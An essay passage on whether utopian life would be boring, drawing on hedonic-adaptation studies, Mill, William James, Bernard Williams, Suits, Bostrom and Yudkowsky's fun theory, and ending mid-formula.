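If good things stop pleasing people once they are used to them, Orwell would be right about life as well as literature. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the tendency of feelings to return towards their usual level after a change for better or worse. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, trace the most pessimistic version of this idea to Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell, who described a "hedonic treadmill" in 1971. In Brickman and Campbell's theory, each improvement raises the standard by which people judge the next, so satisfaction always fades. They inferred that people with moderately unhappy childhoods would become the happiest adults.

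Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein put the idea into two equations in 1999, and these show what Orwell would need to be true:

- Pleasure now = *c* + *f*(*X* − *A*)
- Next *A* = *aX* + (1 − *a*)*A*

*X* is how good things are now, and *A* is the level a person is used to. The function *f* turns the gap between *X* and *A* into a feeling. The speed of adaptation is *a*, and *c* is the pleasure something gives regardless of what came before.

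Suppose someone used to a level of 0 moves to a utopia where everything is always at 8, and *a* is one half. Their usual level rises from 0 to 4, 6 and then 7, so the gap shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, and eventually to almost nothing. If *c* is zero, they end up feeling neutral, as Orwell feared. If *c* is above zero, some of the pleasure never wears off. Frederick and Loewenstein thought some things are inherently good or bad in this way. Luhmann and Intelisano give the example of a new romance, which feels good however many romances came before it.

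The most famous evidence for the hedonic treadmill is weak. In 1978 Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralysed in accidents with a comparison group of 22 people. The winners were not significantly happier than the comparison group, but a study that small could easily have missed a difference. The accident victims were significantly less happy than the others, which popular accounts tend to leave out. The researchers also had no measurements of anyone's happiness from before the win or accident.

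Better studies follow the same people for years, before and after something happens to them. A German survey has asked a large sample about their satisfaction with life every year since 1984. Luhmann and Intelisano reviewed this and similar research, and report that people on average adapt within a few years to marriage, childbirth and divorce, and more slowly to the death of a spouse. Unemployment and disability have more lasting effects. But Lucas (2007), in *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, lists divorce among the events that bring lasting change.

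People can still benefit from a good change after their satisfaction returns to its earlier level. One study found that people who married drifted back to their earlier level, while similar people who stayed single fell below theirs. Marriage seems to have protected the first group from a decline, but they would not have noticed this benefit because their satisfaction did not stay higher than before.

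This matters for utopias because much of what they offer is protection. If unemployment and disability do lasting harm, a society that prevents them permanently improves people's lives, even if nobody there is thrilled to have a job. Such a benefit is very hard to dramatise. The research also suggests how to slow adaptation to pleasures. *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness* reports that the variety of people's spending on pleasures predicted how good they felt later, while the total amount did not. The effect was small, about the same size as that of marriage in the same data. It suggests that Voltaire's king, who endlessly repeated the same four amusements, would have done better with more variety.

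None of these researchers studied people who had lived all their lives without serious trouble. Yudkowsky mentions people born unable to feel physical pain. If small discomforts always came to feel as bad as large ones once the large ones were gone, these people might find too little pleasure intolerable, but he says he has never heard of this happening. They can still be lonely or bereaved, though, so they have plenty of other bad experiences to contrast with good ones.

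### Judging a life from outside

Readers of a utopia have to predict what it would be like to live in a place they have never been. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy*, tested a much easier version of this prediction. They surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the American Midwest and two in Southern California. Some students rated their own satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to +5. Others guessed the ratings of a student at another university who shared their values and interests.

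The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after adjustment for differences between the groups of students.

| Satisfaction with | Actual gap | Gap predicted by Midwesterners | Gap predicted by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Finances | 0.08 | −0.32 | 0.26 |

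Both groups of students expected Californians to be happier, but Californians weren't. The students were right that Californians liked their weather more, but wrongly assumed that weather matters much when people judge their whole lives. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, in which attention to one part of a life leads people to exaggerate how much that part matters. The students rated climate as more important for someone in the other region than for someone in their own.

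The economics site Econlib (2010) suggests instead that the higher cost of living in pleasant places may cancel out the benefit of the sunshine. That could be true of the general population, but these students were almost equally satisfied with their finances in both regions. However, students rarely buy houses, and people in different places may mean different things by a 3 on the scale.

A reader told that a society has no conflict is like a Midwesterner thinking about sunshine. The missing conflict is the most striking difference from home, so it dominates how the reader imagines life there, and the reader overlooks friends, meals and work. This may make utopias seem duller than they would be. The same illusion can also make a utopia seem better than it would be, if an author gets readers to think only about the four-hour working day. This is a reason to distrust quick verdicts on unfamiliar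 lives, whether good or bad.

Schkade and Kahneman add that people tend to judge a condition by imagining the change into it. Someone who pictures becoming paralysed will overestimate how much paralysis affects the years that follow. Among 119 students, those who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics were in a bad mood 43% of the time and a good mood 32%. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20% and 53%. Readers can make the same mistake in reverse about a utopia with no illness or poverty. They imagine the relief of arriving and then, like Orwell, notice that it would wear off, but they are less likely to imagine ordinary life there ten years later.

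Contrast seems to matter more to people imagining an experience than to people having it. In *Consuming experience*, Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) asked some Harvard students to predict how much they would enjoy potato chips after eating either sardines or chocolate, and had others eat the food. On a scale up to 143, the predictors expected to enjoy the chips more after sardines (115) than after chocolate (75), but the eaters gave almost the same ratings (94 and 97). Eating left them little attention for comparing the foods. Gilbert gives an everyday example in the Harvard Gazette's *Attentional collapse causes an inability to imagine future satisfaction* (2008). A family reunion sounds dull beside a trip to Bermuda, but people who are busy greeting relatives and grilling hamburgers hardly think about Bermuda.

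Eating chips for a few minutes is very different from spending a lifetime in utopia, but another of the experiments suggests when Orwell's worry would apply. When Morewedge and colleagues made students wait 45 seconds between chips, instead of the usual 15, the contrast came back, and students enjoyed the chips more with sardines on the table than with chocolate. People compare when they have little else to occupy them. Residents of a utopia might therefore badly need memories of hardship if they had nothing to do, but rarely need them to enjoy something that absorbed them.

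### When a dull page is a warning

Dullness on the page can therefore come from a real defect in the society, but it doesn't have to. One way to tell is to ask what a writer would have to add to make the description interesting. If the answer is a murder or an invasion, the residents wouldn't want it, and its absence counts in the society's favour. If the answer is jokes, love affairs, arguments or work that somebody cares about getting right, the residents would probably miss those things as much as the reader does.

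The Houyhnhnms lack things of the second kind. Swift removed passion and physical love from their lives along with quarrels and disorder, and they would be poor company even if he had written about them brilliantly. The Cratchits, by contrast, would make a much weaker chapter if they had a decent wage and a doctor for Tiny Tim, but Orwell himself wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's illness would be unthinkable.

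## Would life with nothing left to fix be dull?

Some people would hesitate to move to a utopia even if it had jokes, love affairs and absorbing work, and nobody there was ill, poor or afraid. They suspect that life becomes dull once everything is in order. This is a worry about eudaimonic stasis, a state in which everyone flourishes and nothing remains to change or strive for. (*Eudaimonia* is the ancient Greek word for flourishing.) People could have this worry even if nobody had ever written a novel about utopia.

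People could still have things to do when nothing was left to fix. A composer who writes a string quartet isn't repairing anything, and could go on writing quartets after disease and injustice had ended. The premise of most utopias is only that such troubles end. That leaves open whether worthwhile activity would end with them, and whether people would be bored even if it didn't.

### Mill's question

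The English philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted from the age of 15 to be "a reformer of the world". He thought he could safely build his happiness on this aim because there would always be more progress to make. In his *Autobiography*, he recalls that in the autumn of 1826, when he was 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all his aims in life came true and every change he hoped for in institutions and opinions happened at that instant. He realised that he would not, and felt that he "seemed to have nothing left to live for".

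He spent the winter in dejection, working out of habit and giving speeches he could hardly remember afterwards. He came to suspect that the trouble was "a flaw in life itself". If the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, perhaps life's pleasures would stop being pleasures without struggle and privation to sustain them. He even worried that the world would run out of music. An octave has only so many notes, few of their combinations are beautiful, and he thought composers must have found most of the good ones already. In the two centuries since, composers have kept finding good new music in much the same notes.

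Mill's "No" is weak evidence about utopia. By his own account, before he asked the question he was already in "a dull state of nerves", in which things he normally enjoyed seemed insipid. Someone in that condition might give the same answer about almost any future. He also blamed his education more than the reforms. He thought his teachers had used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the public good, then trained him in a habit of analysis that destroyed the association.

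Mill began to recover within about six months, while reading the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel. He wept at a passage in which a boy whose father has just died resolves to be everything to his family. From then on he could gradually enjoy sunshine, books and conversation again, though he relapsed several times. In 1828 he read Wordsworth, whose poems gave him a kind of joy that had "no connexion with struggle" and that every improvement in human life would make richer. He concluded that there was real, permanent happiness in quiet contemplation, and so answered his own question in utopia's favour.

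He also came to think that people become happy only by aiming at something other than their own happiness. This conclusion is less comfortable for utopians, because it implies that the residents of a utopia need something else to aim at. But his examples include "some art or pursuit" followed for its own sake, as well as the improvement of mankind, and people can pursue an art even when nobody is in trouble.

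### James at Chautauqua

Mill only imagined a perfected society, but the American psychologist and philosopher William James describes visiting a small working model of one in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology* (1899). The Assembly Grounds at Chautauqua Lake, in New York State, were a summer town where many thousands of people came for study and wholesome recreation. The town had a college, model schools, every sort of sport, a chorus of seven hundred voices and constantly running soda fountains. There was no poverty, drunkenness or crime, and there were no police. James came for a day out of curiosity and was so charmed that he stayed for a week.

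When James left Chautauqua, he caught himself saying, "Ouf! what a relief!" He found the place tame and its culture second-rate, and complained of "this atrocious harmlessness of all things". He wanted something savage to restore the balance, even if it were as bad as an Armenian massacre. The Ottoman Empire had seen such massacres only a few years earlier, and the survivors would presumably have preferred Chautauqua. James decided that the place lacked danger and strain. He thought that human emotions seem to need the sight of a struggle, and that once people are merely eating the fruits of victory, "things become ignoble".

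People often quote this part of the talk, but James then revised his view. On the train towards Buffalo he saw a workman on the edge of a very tall iron framework, and realised that he had been looking at life "with the eyes of a remote spectator". He now saw heroism on every railway bridge and in every cattle yard. For a while he thought that hard manual labour might be the only real virtue. Then he considered the account of Walter Wyckoff, who had joined a gang of unskilled labourers demolishing buildings at West Point. Wyckoff found the work dull, took no pride in it, and longed for the signal to stop.

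James therefore rejected the idea that struggle is enough to make a life significant. He thought a person also needs an ideal, meaning an aim that they consciously hold and that is new to them, and must pursue it with courage and endurance. He thought people would have the chance to do this in any state of society, and he was sure that even the people at Chautauqua had some inner stress that he hadn't seen.

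James's relief on leaving is good evidence that an intelligent visitor can find a pleasant place stifling, but weaker evidence about what living there would be like, because he had little to do except watch. He himself says that danger and struggle excite "the looker-on at life". A soprano trying to keep up with the rest of the 700-voice chorus might have had a more strenuous week. Readers of a utopia are in a similar position to James, since they see many contented people but take no part in what those people are doing.

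### Could a person run out of interests?

Some philosophers have asked whether a life lasting centuries would become dull. The English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed this in his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*, named after a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos's father gives her an elixir of life in the sixteenth century. She is now 342 and stopped ageing at 42. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, finds singing no different from silence, and dies after refusing another dose.

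Williams thought that this was more than one woman's bad luck. He distinguished between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire assumes that you are going to stay alive, as when you want painkillers or a decent coat. You can want these while wishing that your life were over. A categorical desire gives you a reason to stay alive in the first place, such as wanting to finish a novel or see a child grow up. Makropulos has run out of categorical desires, and Williams argued that anyone would in the end, because of a dilemma:

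- If your character stays the same, only certain kinds of thing can interest you, and sooner or later you will have done them all.
- If your character changes so that new things interest you, the person enjoying them may no longer be you, or may at least have a life unconnected with anything you want now.

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that a fixed character need not lead to boredom. He granted that some pleasures are self-exhausting. If you climb a mountain only to prove you can, you have no reason to climb it again. But other pleasures are repeatable, such as good food, music, sex and prayer. People tire of them for an evening and want them again later. According to a 2020 summary of the paper on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, Fischer thought people had to spread these pleasures out, not repeat them mechanically, to enjoy them. *Life Is Good*, in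 The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of someone who takes a break from astrophysics to walk by a stream, has dinner with a friend, works on a novel or practises the piano for a few days, and then goes back to physics refreshed. There is no obvious reason why this couldn't go on indefinitely.

Williams could answer that these are mostly conditional desires. A person may enjoy every breakfast without seeing it as a reason to live another thousand years. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Mitchell-Yellin and Fischer (2014) therefore add projects to pleasures as reasons to keep living. They suspect that their opponents picture life as a library with a fixed number of books, which an immortal reader must eventually finish. But people keep writing new books, and a friendship can stay worthwhile after you have learned everything about your friend.

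Their first example of an endless project, though, is curing diseases, and they suggest new ones will always turn up. This would keep an immortal doctor busy in our world, but not in a utopia where medicine has succeeded. Some of the repeatable pleasures have a similar weakness. Cold water stays delicious because people keep getting thirsty, so a society that abolished every bodily need would lose that pleasure. The objection applies much less to novels, friendship and love.

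The other half of the dilemma seems weaker. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) points out that toddlers have good reason to grow up, even though they will become adults with interests that no toddler would consider. If that change doesn't make growing up pointless, it's not obvious why a later one should make another century of life pointless. The comparison isn't perfect, because a toddler has no considered plan of life to lose, but adults change too. Plenty of people at 60 care about things that would have baffled them at 20, and few of them think the person they were at 20 has died.

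Williams's argument is also more about very long life than about utopia. Makropulos lives in ordinary Europe rather than a perfect society, under a series of false names, and outlives nearly everyone she meets, which might make anyone cold. The argument applies to a utopia only if its residents live enormously long lives, so one where people died at 90 would avoid the problem. Even if they lived far longer, whether they got bored seems to depend on the person. Some people are interested in almost everything, and others are happy with one narrow hobby for as long as they can pursue it.

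### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits imagined a world where every need is met and asked what would be left to do. His book *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a dialogue whose hero is the insect from Aesop's fable that plays all summer while the ants work. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* describes the Grasshopper's Utopia as a place where an army of docile robots satisfies every material need instantly. Suits also supposed that nobody has psychological troubles and that scientists have discovered everything there is to know. He concluded that people would spend their lives playing games.

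His definition of a game matters here, because it covers much more than tennis. Suits held that playing a game has four parts:

- **A goal that can be described without mentioning the game**, such as a ball passing through a hoop.
- **Permitted means** of reaching it, such as throwing the ball.
- **Rules that forbid more efficient means**, such as using a ladder.
- **A certain attitude**: the players accept the rules just because the rules make the activity possible.

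He shortened this to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Marginalian (2026), in an essay on the book, adds that Suits distinguished winning, which makes sense only within a particular game, from a player's reason for taking part, such as wealth or glory, which is a life goal outside the game.

In Suits's Utopia, anyone can have any result at once, so every obstacle is unnecessary, and anybody who chooses to overcome one is playing a game. Carpentry and science would survive there as games. Suits imagined John Striver, who wants to build a house with his own hands though he could have one immediately, and William Seeker, who wants to solve a scientific problem without looking up the answer.

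Games might not be the only activity to survive. A machine could produce violin music more efficiently than someone learning the instrument, but the learner wants to play the violin, and there is no more efficient way of doing that than playing it. The same is true of walking in the woods or talking to a friend. Suits also thought that art would die out, because it depends on human hopes and frustrations. But his games would produce those too, and a novelist could write about someone who had just lost a final. Some philosophers of sport see a further problem, since a society with losers doesn't sound like Utopia. Others suggest that its games would be cooperative, like two table tennis players trying to keep a rally going for as long as they can.

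Suits himself had a more serious doubt. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of Utopia's downfall. The Strivers and Seekers can't bear the thought that their life's work is only a game, so they persuade themselves, and then everybody else, that handmade houses are better than the ones the machines supply. They come to see the machines as enemies and outlaw them. In time everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital to human survival, and people again play games only to fill the gaps between serious tasks. If somebody convinced them that they had been playing all along, they would feel that their lives had been worth nothing. The philosopher Vossen, whose work Research Outreach presents, calls this a choice between "delusion and oblivion".

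People already choose to do things that machines can do better. Marathon runners know that a train would cover the distance faster. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still play chess, knowing that the results don't matter to humanity. But runners and chess players also have jobs, children and bills, so they have never had to build their whole lives around games. Some of Suits's later readers think the crisis would mainly affect the first generation in Utopia, who grew up feeling necessary. Their grandchildren might find a life of games as normal as children now find playing in the garden.

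### Bostrom's solved world

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) covers these questions in the most detail. It is written as a week of fictional lectures by a professor who shares Bostrom's name. Bostrom assumes a "solved world", in which technology is about as advanced as it can be and people govern themselves well. He describes two ways human effort could become redundant there.

In shallow redundancy, machines do every job better and more cheaply than people can, so nobody works for a living. Retired people and heirs already live without working, and they fill their time with activities such as keeping fit, studying, shopping and looking after children.

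Deep redundancy affects those activities as well. People go to the gym partly for their health, but in a solved world a pill could have the same effect. They study Spanish to speak it, but a direct change to the brain could teach them overnight. They shop for a sofa, but a machine that knew their tastes could choose one they liked better. Even some of what parents do for their children would no longer need a parent. People could still do all of these things, but they could get the same results without the effort.

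Bostrom thinks boredom is the easy problem for people with nothing left to fix, since their advanced technology would presumably let them alter their own minds so that they never felt bored again. *Utopic Nightmares*, a post on an internet forum, similarly proposes removing boredom or letting people decide when to feel it. A reader replied that this would be morally repugnant, and that a utopia in a steady state was just a drawn-out way of dying. The poster then asked whether the reader would accept feeling the thrill of discovery directly if there were no new truths left to discover, and the reader said no.

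The reader evidently wanted something other than a feeling, and Bostrom's distinction between boredom and boringness helps explain what. Boredom is a state of mind, while boringness is a property of what someone is doing. The political philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure was counting blades of grass. The man isn't bored, but many people would call his life boring and wouldn't want it for their children. Engineers could get rid of boredom by changing people's brains, but a utopia would avoid boringness only if it contained enough that was worth being interested in.

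The forum reader thought that problems would never run out, citing a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a consistent list of axioms covers basic arithmetic, and a computer could generate the list, then the axioms neither prove nor disprove some statements about numbers. Mathematicians can add a new axiom to settle one of these statements, but others will remain, so there is always more mathematics to do. This shows that the supply of problems is infinite, but not that people would keep caring about them. The post's author asked whether such problems would be any more exciting than the next digit of pi. Yudkowsky's fun theory also relies on novelty to prevent boredom, but it has to be the right kind of novelty.

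Bostrom suggests that if we measure how interesting a life is by the importance of its discoveries, most of us are already past the most interesting part. A baby discovers that there are solid objects, and then that there are other people, and hardly any adult learns anything as important. By that measure, the decline begins before nursery school, so utopia would not be its cause.

He then lists things that would keep their value once effort no longer had a practical use. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

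| What survives | Example | Why a machine doesn't make it redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Enjoying a swim | Its value doesn't depend on any further result |
| Rich experience | Watching a storm, or understanding a proof | Having the experience is the point |
| Activity for its own sake | Dancing | Nobody else can do your dancing for you |
| Artificial purpose | Climbing a mountain without oxygen | The aim includes the restriction |
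| Social and cultural ties | Visiting a grave, as you promised | Only you can keep your promise |

Artificial purposes are close to Suits's games. Purposes that come from other people are perhaps more reassuring, because nobody has to make them up. If your daughter wants you in particular to teach her to swim, you have something to do that no machine can do for you.

Some readers of Bostrom's book object that the problem is not new. Bertie Wooster, in P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, has all the money he needs and a valet who solves every difficulty, yet aunts and accidental engagements still keep him busy. These readers add that many people lack a purpose today, so it's unfair to hold this against utopia. Others reply that a utopia ought to do better than the present. Some are troubled by the idea of engineering people to find everything meaningful, and compare the result to Nietzsche's "last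 man", who boasts of having invented happiness but has only stopped wanting anything difficult. Bostrom's defenders answer that the new minds might feel a depth of meaning that nobody can now conceive, far from the last man's cosy contentment. Other readers doubt the assumption that a solved world would have solved science.

### Is the fault in the world or in the people?

One way to tell whether boredom in a utopia comes from the world or from its residents' temperament is to ask what would cure it. The world was missing something if residents stop being bored when they get a wider choice of things to do, or people who want their company. Their temperament is the cause if only a change in themselves would help.

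By this test, the cause of Mill's crisis lay mostly in Mill himself. He recovered by reading poems, and British society was just as imperfect in 1828 as in 1826. Chautauqua is a mixed case. James's craving for danger was his own, but a town that offers only improving lectures and ice-cream soda is narrow, and a few rowdier theatres might have helped. Makropulos's boredom would count against her world only if it offered nothing that someone like her could come to care about.

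A matter of temperament may still be important. If most people now alive would be miserable without real problems to solve, a world without such problems would be bad for them, at least until they adapted. It could still be an excellent world for people who grew up in it. Another option is to alter the present generation's minds to suit that world, but the reader who preferred death to endless engineered happiness would presumably object.

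Deep redundancy is harder to attribute to temperament, because it is a fact about the world that strangers no longer need your help. A nurse in a society that has abolished illness may be cheerful, busy and much loved, but she can no longer save anyone's life, and a change of mood wouldn't alter that. She has lost something real. But her patients were never ill for her benefit, and they have gained much more than she has lost.

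## What is fun theory, and do its rules yield a world people would want?

Fun theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's attempt to say what would make a very good future worth living in over the long run. Bostrom lists what would keep its value in a world with nothing left to fix. Yudkowsky gives rules for designing such a world so that its residents have things to do and care about doing them. Some people would love the result, but others would find it tiring or worse.

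### Where fun theory came from

Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts between December 2008 and January 2009, and summarized their advice in *31 Laws of Fun*. In *Serious Stories*, he wrote that every utopia so far had been, to some degree, a place where you wouldn't want to live. He was also answering people who treat endless boredom as a decisive objection to much longer lives, and sometimes to the idea of a better future. Philosophers had already found flaws in that argument, but he thought it would keep sounding plausible until somebody could describe a long life that wasn't dull.

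Yudkowsky also had religion in mind. Believers sometimes defend God for making a world with so much hardship by saying that hardship teaches self-reliance. He replied that anyone designing a world to teach self-reliance could do much better than ours, where a person can lose both legs because a stranger drove carelessly.

His other reason was artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky worked on making powerful AI safe, and he expected such a system to arrange the future to suit whatever goals its makers gave it, so leaving one thing out of those goals could ruin everything. *Fun Theory*, a reference page on the internet forum LessWrong, describes the common mistake of picking one thing people value, such as pleasure, and maximising it alone.

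Yudkowsky's example of an easily forgotten value is boredom. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he ranks it with sympathy and consciousness among the three human qualities most important to preserve in the future. He doesn't expect every intelligent mind to have it. An efficient machine explores only while exploring is useful, and from then on repeats the best method it has found. An AI that valued human excitement but not novelty might therefore find the most exciting experience possible and fill the universe with minds having it over and over.

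### The main rules and how they work

One group of rules corrects for mistakes people make when they imagine the future. "You'll never have to work again" is wonderful news to an exhausted peasant, but Yudkowsky asks what the peasant will be doing two months later. He tells authors to picture a typical day for someone who has lived in the utopia for a while. This guards against the mistake Schkade and Kahneman described, of judging a condition by imagining what it is like to enter it. He also warns against filling the day with things people think they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns.

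*High Challenge* (2008) explains the rule about work with a joke about computer games. Suppose machines do everything and people play games to pass the time. Good games are difficult, so someone writes a program to help players who get stuck. One programmer is then making the game harder while another makes it easier, and it would be simpler to write an easy game instead. Eventually everyone is staring at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky concludes that a good future should clear away low-quality work to make room for high-quality work.

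He doesn't think a struggle is always worth having. He says that if you had spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offered you one for thirty dollars, you should buy it, because the patients' suffering matters far more than your enjoyment of the search. But once people have cured cancer, they need something else to do, so he wants long-run goals that are good to pursue as well as to reach. In a race, for instance, the runners should make a real effort, have a real chance of losing and be conscious of the experience.

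Yudkowsky thinks people get bored when an activity stops teaching them anything. Fast learners reach that point sooner in a game, because they see that the tenth level is the ninth with different colours. But people who become more intelligent can also take on problems they couldn't have understood before. He wants people to grow more intelligent, but slowly enough to absorb what they have lived through.

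He exempts some kinds of repetition, since nobody should get bored with breathing or thinking itself. But he admits to a "small unreasonable fear" that if he ever fully understood intelligence, every new problem would look like the same procedure, just as every game might look the same to a chess computer that could watch its own code.

Another rule is that each person's life should keep getting better. Frederick and Loewenstein's equations for hedonic adaptation, discussed above, show how this could keep people happy. If conditions improve by a fixed amount *g* in every period, the level a person is used to never catches up, and the gap settles at *g*/*a*, where *a* is the speed of adaptation. If *a* is one half and conditions improve by 1 point per period, they end up permanently 2 points above what people are used to.

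Yudkowsky calculated that if a good life took exponentially more resources over time, even a galaxy would support a mind for only some thousands of years. For example, if a mind started with one kilogram of matter and had to double it every century, a galaxy of about 10⁴² kilograms would allow roughly 140 doublings, so the mind would run out of matter after about 14,000 years.

He also wants the improvements to come as surprises. People should have good reason to look forward to the future without knowing exactly what it holds. Someone told about a gift years in advance enjoys the news but then has to wait, and the present may seem poor by comparison.

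Futuristic utopias tend to offer people more and more buttons that do things they understand less and less. Yudkowsky prefers the example of hunter-gatherers, who whittled their own flutes and then played them. He wants people to rely on their own minds and bodies, and on tools they know how to build, so that they grow stronger over time. Their actions should also have lasting consequences. A long series of superb video games doesn't make a life story, because nothing that happens in one game matters in the next.

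The least intuitive rules limit offers of help. Extra options can hurt because people dwell on what they gave up. A diner may be happier choosing from two desserts than from fourteen. A shortcut past a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who refuses the shortcut. Some offers, such as extremely pleasant drugs or a perfectly realistic virtual world, are dangerous because people have to refuse them every day of their lives. Someone with a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving in each day would have a 77% chance of giving in within 400 years. Yudkowsky would put difficult locks on such things, in the hope that anyone able to open them would be wise enough to be careful.

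Finally, he would shrink the group that people compare themselves with. Our ancestors lived in bands of about 50, where a person could be the best at something and have some influence over the band's decisions. Today we see news of the richest and prettiest of several billion people as if they lived next door, and hardly anyone can talk a government out of a bad decision.

### Five rules applied to a world without work

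Suppose that nobody has to work any more. Ana, who used to pack boxes in a warehouse, hears the news and is delighted. Five of the rules, applied in turn, would change her future like this:

1. **Picture a typical day.** Ten years later, it is an ordinary Tuesday. This removes the relief of leaving the warehouse, which wore off long ago, and exposes an empty diary.
2. **Replace drudgery with high-quality challenge.** The warehouse stays closed, but Ana takes up building wooden boats, which is difficult and takes years to learn.
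3. **Let people live by their own strength.** This removes the machine that would make a perfect boat on request. It adds hand tools that Ana understands and can mend.
4. **Give actions lasting consequences.** Ana's boats now go to sea with her friends in them. She can no longer press a button to undo a badly sealed joint, but she can earn a reputation and take on an apprentice.
5. **Keep the comparison group small.** Ana stops seeing daily pictures of the best boats on earth. She belongs to a harbour of about fifty people, and may be the best there at shaping planks.

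The harbour is much easier to want than an empty diary, at least for Ana. Her neighbour Piet, who likes sailing but hates carpentry, was happy until the third step took away his boat.

### The case against the Culture

Yudkowsky treats Banks's Culture as the standard that other utopias should surpass, but in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) he finds that it breaks many of his rules. Its citizens play very complicated games, but the results have no lasting effect on their lives. When they want something, they ask one of the Minds, which provides it instead of telling them to work it out for themselves. They don't seem to grow cleverer with age, and after about 400 years they usually choose to die.

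Yudkowsky's main complaint is that the Minds exist at all, and he explains it through C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children join the lion Aslan in a war against the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army before they arrive and defeats the witch himself. Yudkowsky thinks the children don't affect the outcome, and that the plot would make more sense without the lion. Similarly, the Minds don't need the Culture's humans, even though those humans "need to be needed".

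Banks writes that the Culture justifies its easy life by its good works among less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor justification, since the Culture's AI Minds could do the good works faster and better, and there might eventually be no one left to help. He thinks a good enough life needs no justification, so if life in the Culture needs one, someone should change it.

He would either keep vastly superior minds away from human affairs or create people who don't mind being surpassed by them. For the real world he suggested building a powerful AI with no experiences of its own, at least at first. People now alive could then grow more intelligent at a comfortable pace and decide for themselves what other minds to create.

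One reader replied that they would never be the main character anyway, so they didn't care who was. This is a good answer if the worry is about leading roles in history, which almost nobody has ever had, but it is weaker for the smaller roles people do have. A village teacher may well be the person thirty children rely on, and a Mind could take that away from her.

Another reader recalled a scene in Banks's *Look to Windward* in which a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It says it could, but argues that this doesn't diminish his achievement, just as people still climb mountains they could reach by helicopter. That argument should comfort someone who values the activity itself, but it would do less for someone who wants to be useful, such as a mountain rescuer.

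Yudkowsky's alternative also has a gap. If people can grow into Minds, some will want to do it immediately, and they will overshadow everyone else. He answered that an authority could separate those who grew too fast from everyone else, or slow their experience of time so that the others could keep up. But an authority that can do this to anybody sounds rather like a Mind itself, even if it has no feelings.

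### Whose idea of fun is it?

A commenter called Robin, presumably the economist Robin Hanson, whose blog first published the posts, complained that Yudkowsky was only sharing his "wish lists" and saw little evidence that most people had the same intuitions. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know what other kind of argument to offer. He thought that if someone asks why a future wouldn't be fun, you can only describe the mental pictures that make you feel that way. That seems fair, but it makes the rules depend on whether other people feel the same about those pictures.

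Many of fun theory's rules don't yield a world people would want. Alicorn (2012), in *Local Ordinances of Fun*, went through the laws one by one and found that several would make her miserable. She responded to the rule about surprises by writing out a long scream. She saw no need for life to keep improving if it was already wonderful, and she often wanted people to tell her things rather than having to discover them herself. On the rule about living by your own strength, she pointed out that hunter-gatherers also listened to music that other people played and carried things in baskets that other people wove. She wanted to play a flute without whittling one, and did not want to "eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah" while learning to make cooking pots.

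Some of Alicorn's criticism is uncharitable. As the commenter Robert Miles pointed out, Yudkowsky had only asked for surroundings that engage the senses more than a windowless office does. Alicorn replied that offices have air conditioning. But she also doubted that any list could suit everyone, and she worried that the people it didn't suit would know their disappointment was somebody's fault. In our world a person without a flute may just be unlucky, but in a designed world somebody has decided that she can't have one yet.

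Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied to Alicorn that the posts were never a set of rules for an AI to enforce. He read them as training in noticing what is wrong with a proposed utopia, and as a warning against writing such rules by hand. He thought an AI's designers should give it a way to work out what the rules should be. On this reading, Yudkowsky wasn't trying to impose his own tastes on everybody, but we also can't learn from the 31 laws what kind of world most people would choose.

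Readers of these posts disagreed even about games. Under *High Challenge*, one reported spending just over 1,000 hours in three years on the online game World of Warcraft, and attributed this to its clear goals, steady rewards and progress that never went backwards. Another said games were no fun without repeated failure. Under *In Praise of Boredom*, the first commenter said that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and like new things mainly as signs of status. Someone suggested in reply that these people's lives vary more than they seem to, and that real repetition would be unbearable.

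One reader there worried about people who would happily go bowling, or play the same racing game, thousands of times. Their pleasures take few resources, while people who need ever more complex novelty would use resources at an exponential rate. The reader proposed splitting the resources equally between the two groups. If novelty-seekers had to double their resources every century, there would be little reason to give them more than half, because the bowlers' half of the galaxy would sustain them for only one more century.

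### Would it be simpler to remove boredom?

*Utopic Nightmares* proposes editing boredom out of the mind, which would make most of these rules unnecessary. It also argues that perfecting people would make them all the same. If everybody deserves the best possible genes and every child deserves the best possible care, then everybody will have the same genes and upbringing, which together form a person. The author felt some horror at this but defended it, because utopias are "scary by design". When a reader asked why there couldn't be harmless variation, the author agreed that people needn't be identical if there was more than one best way to be.

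*Against Against Boredom*, a reply to that post, explains with a simple model why someone might object to removing boredom itself. Imagine a creature that tries to increase *V*, the number of future situations it could still reach. At each moment it feels a reward, *R*, which depends on how *V* has just changed:

*R* = change in *V* + *c*

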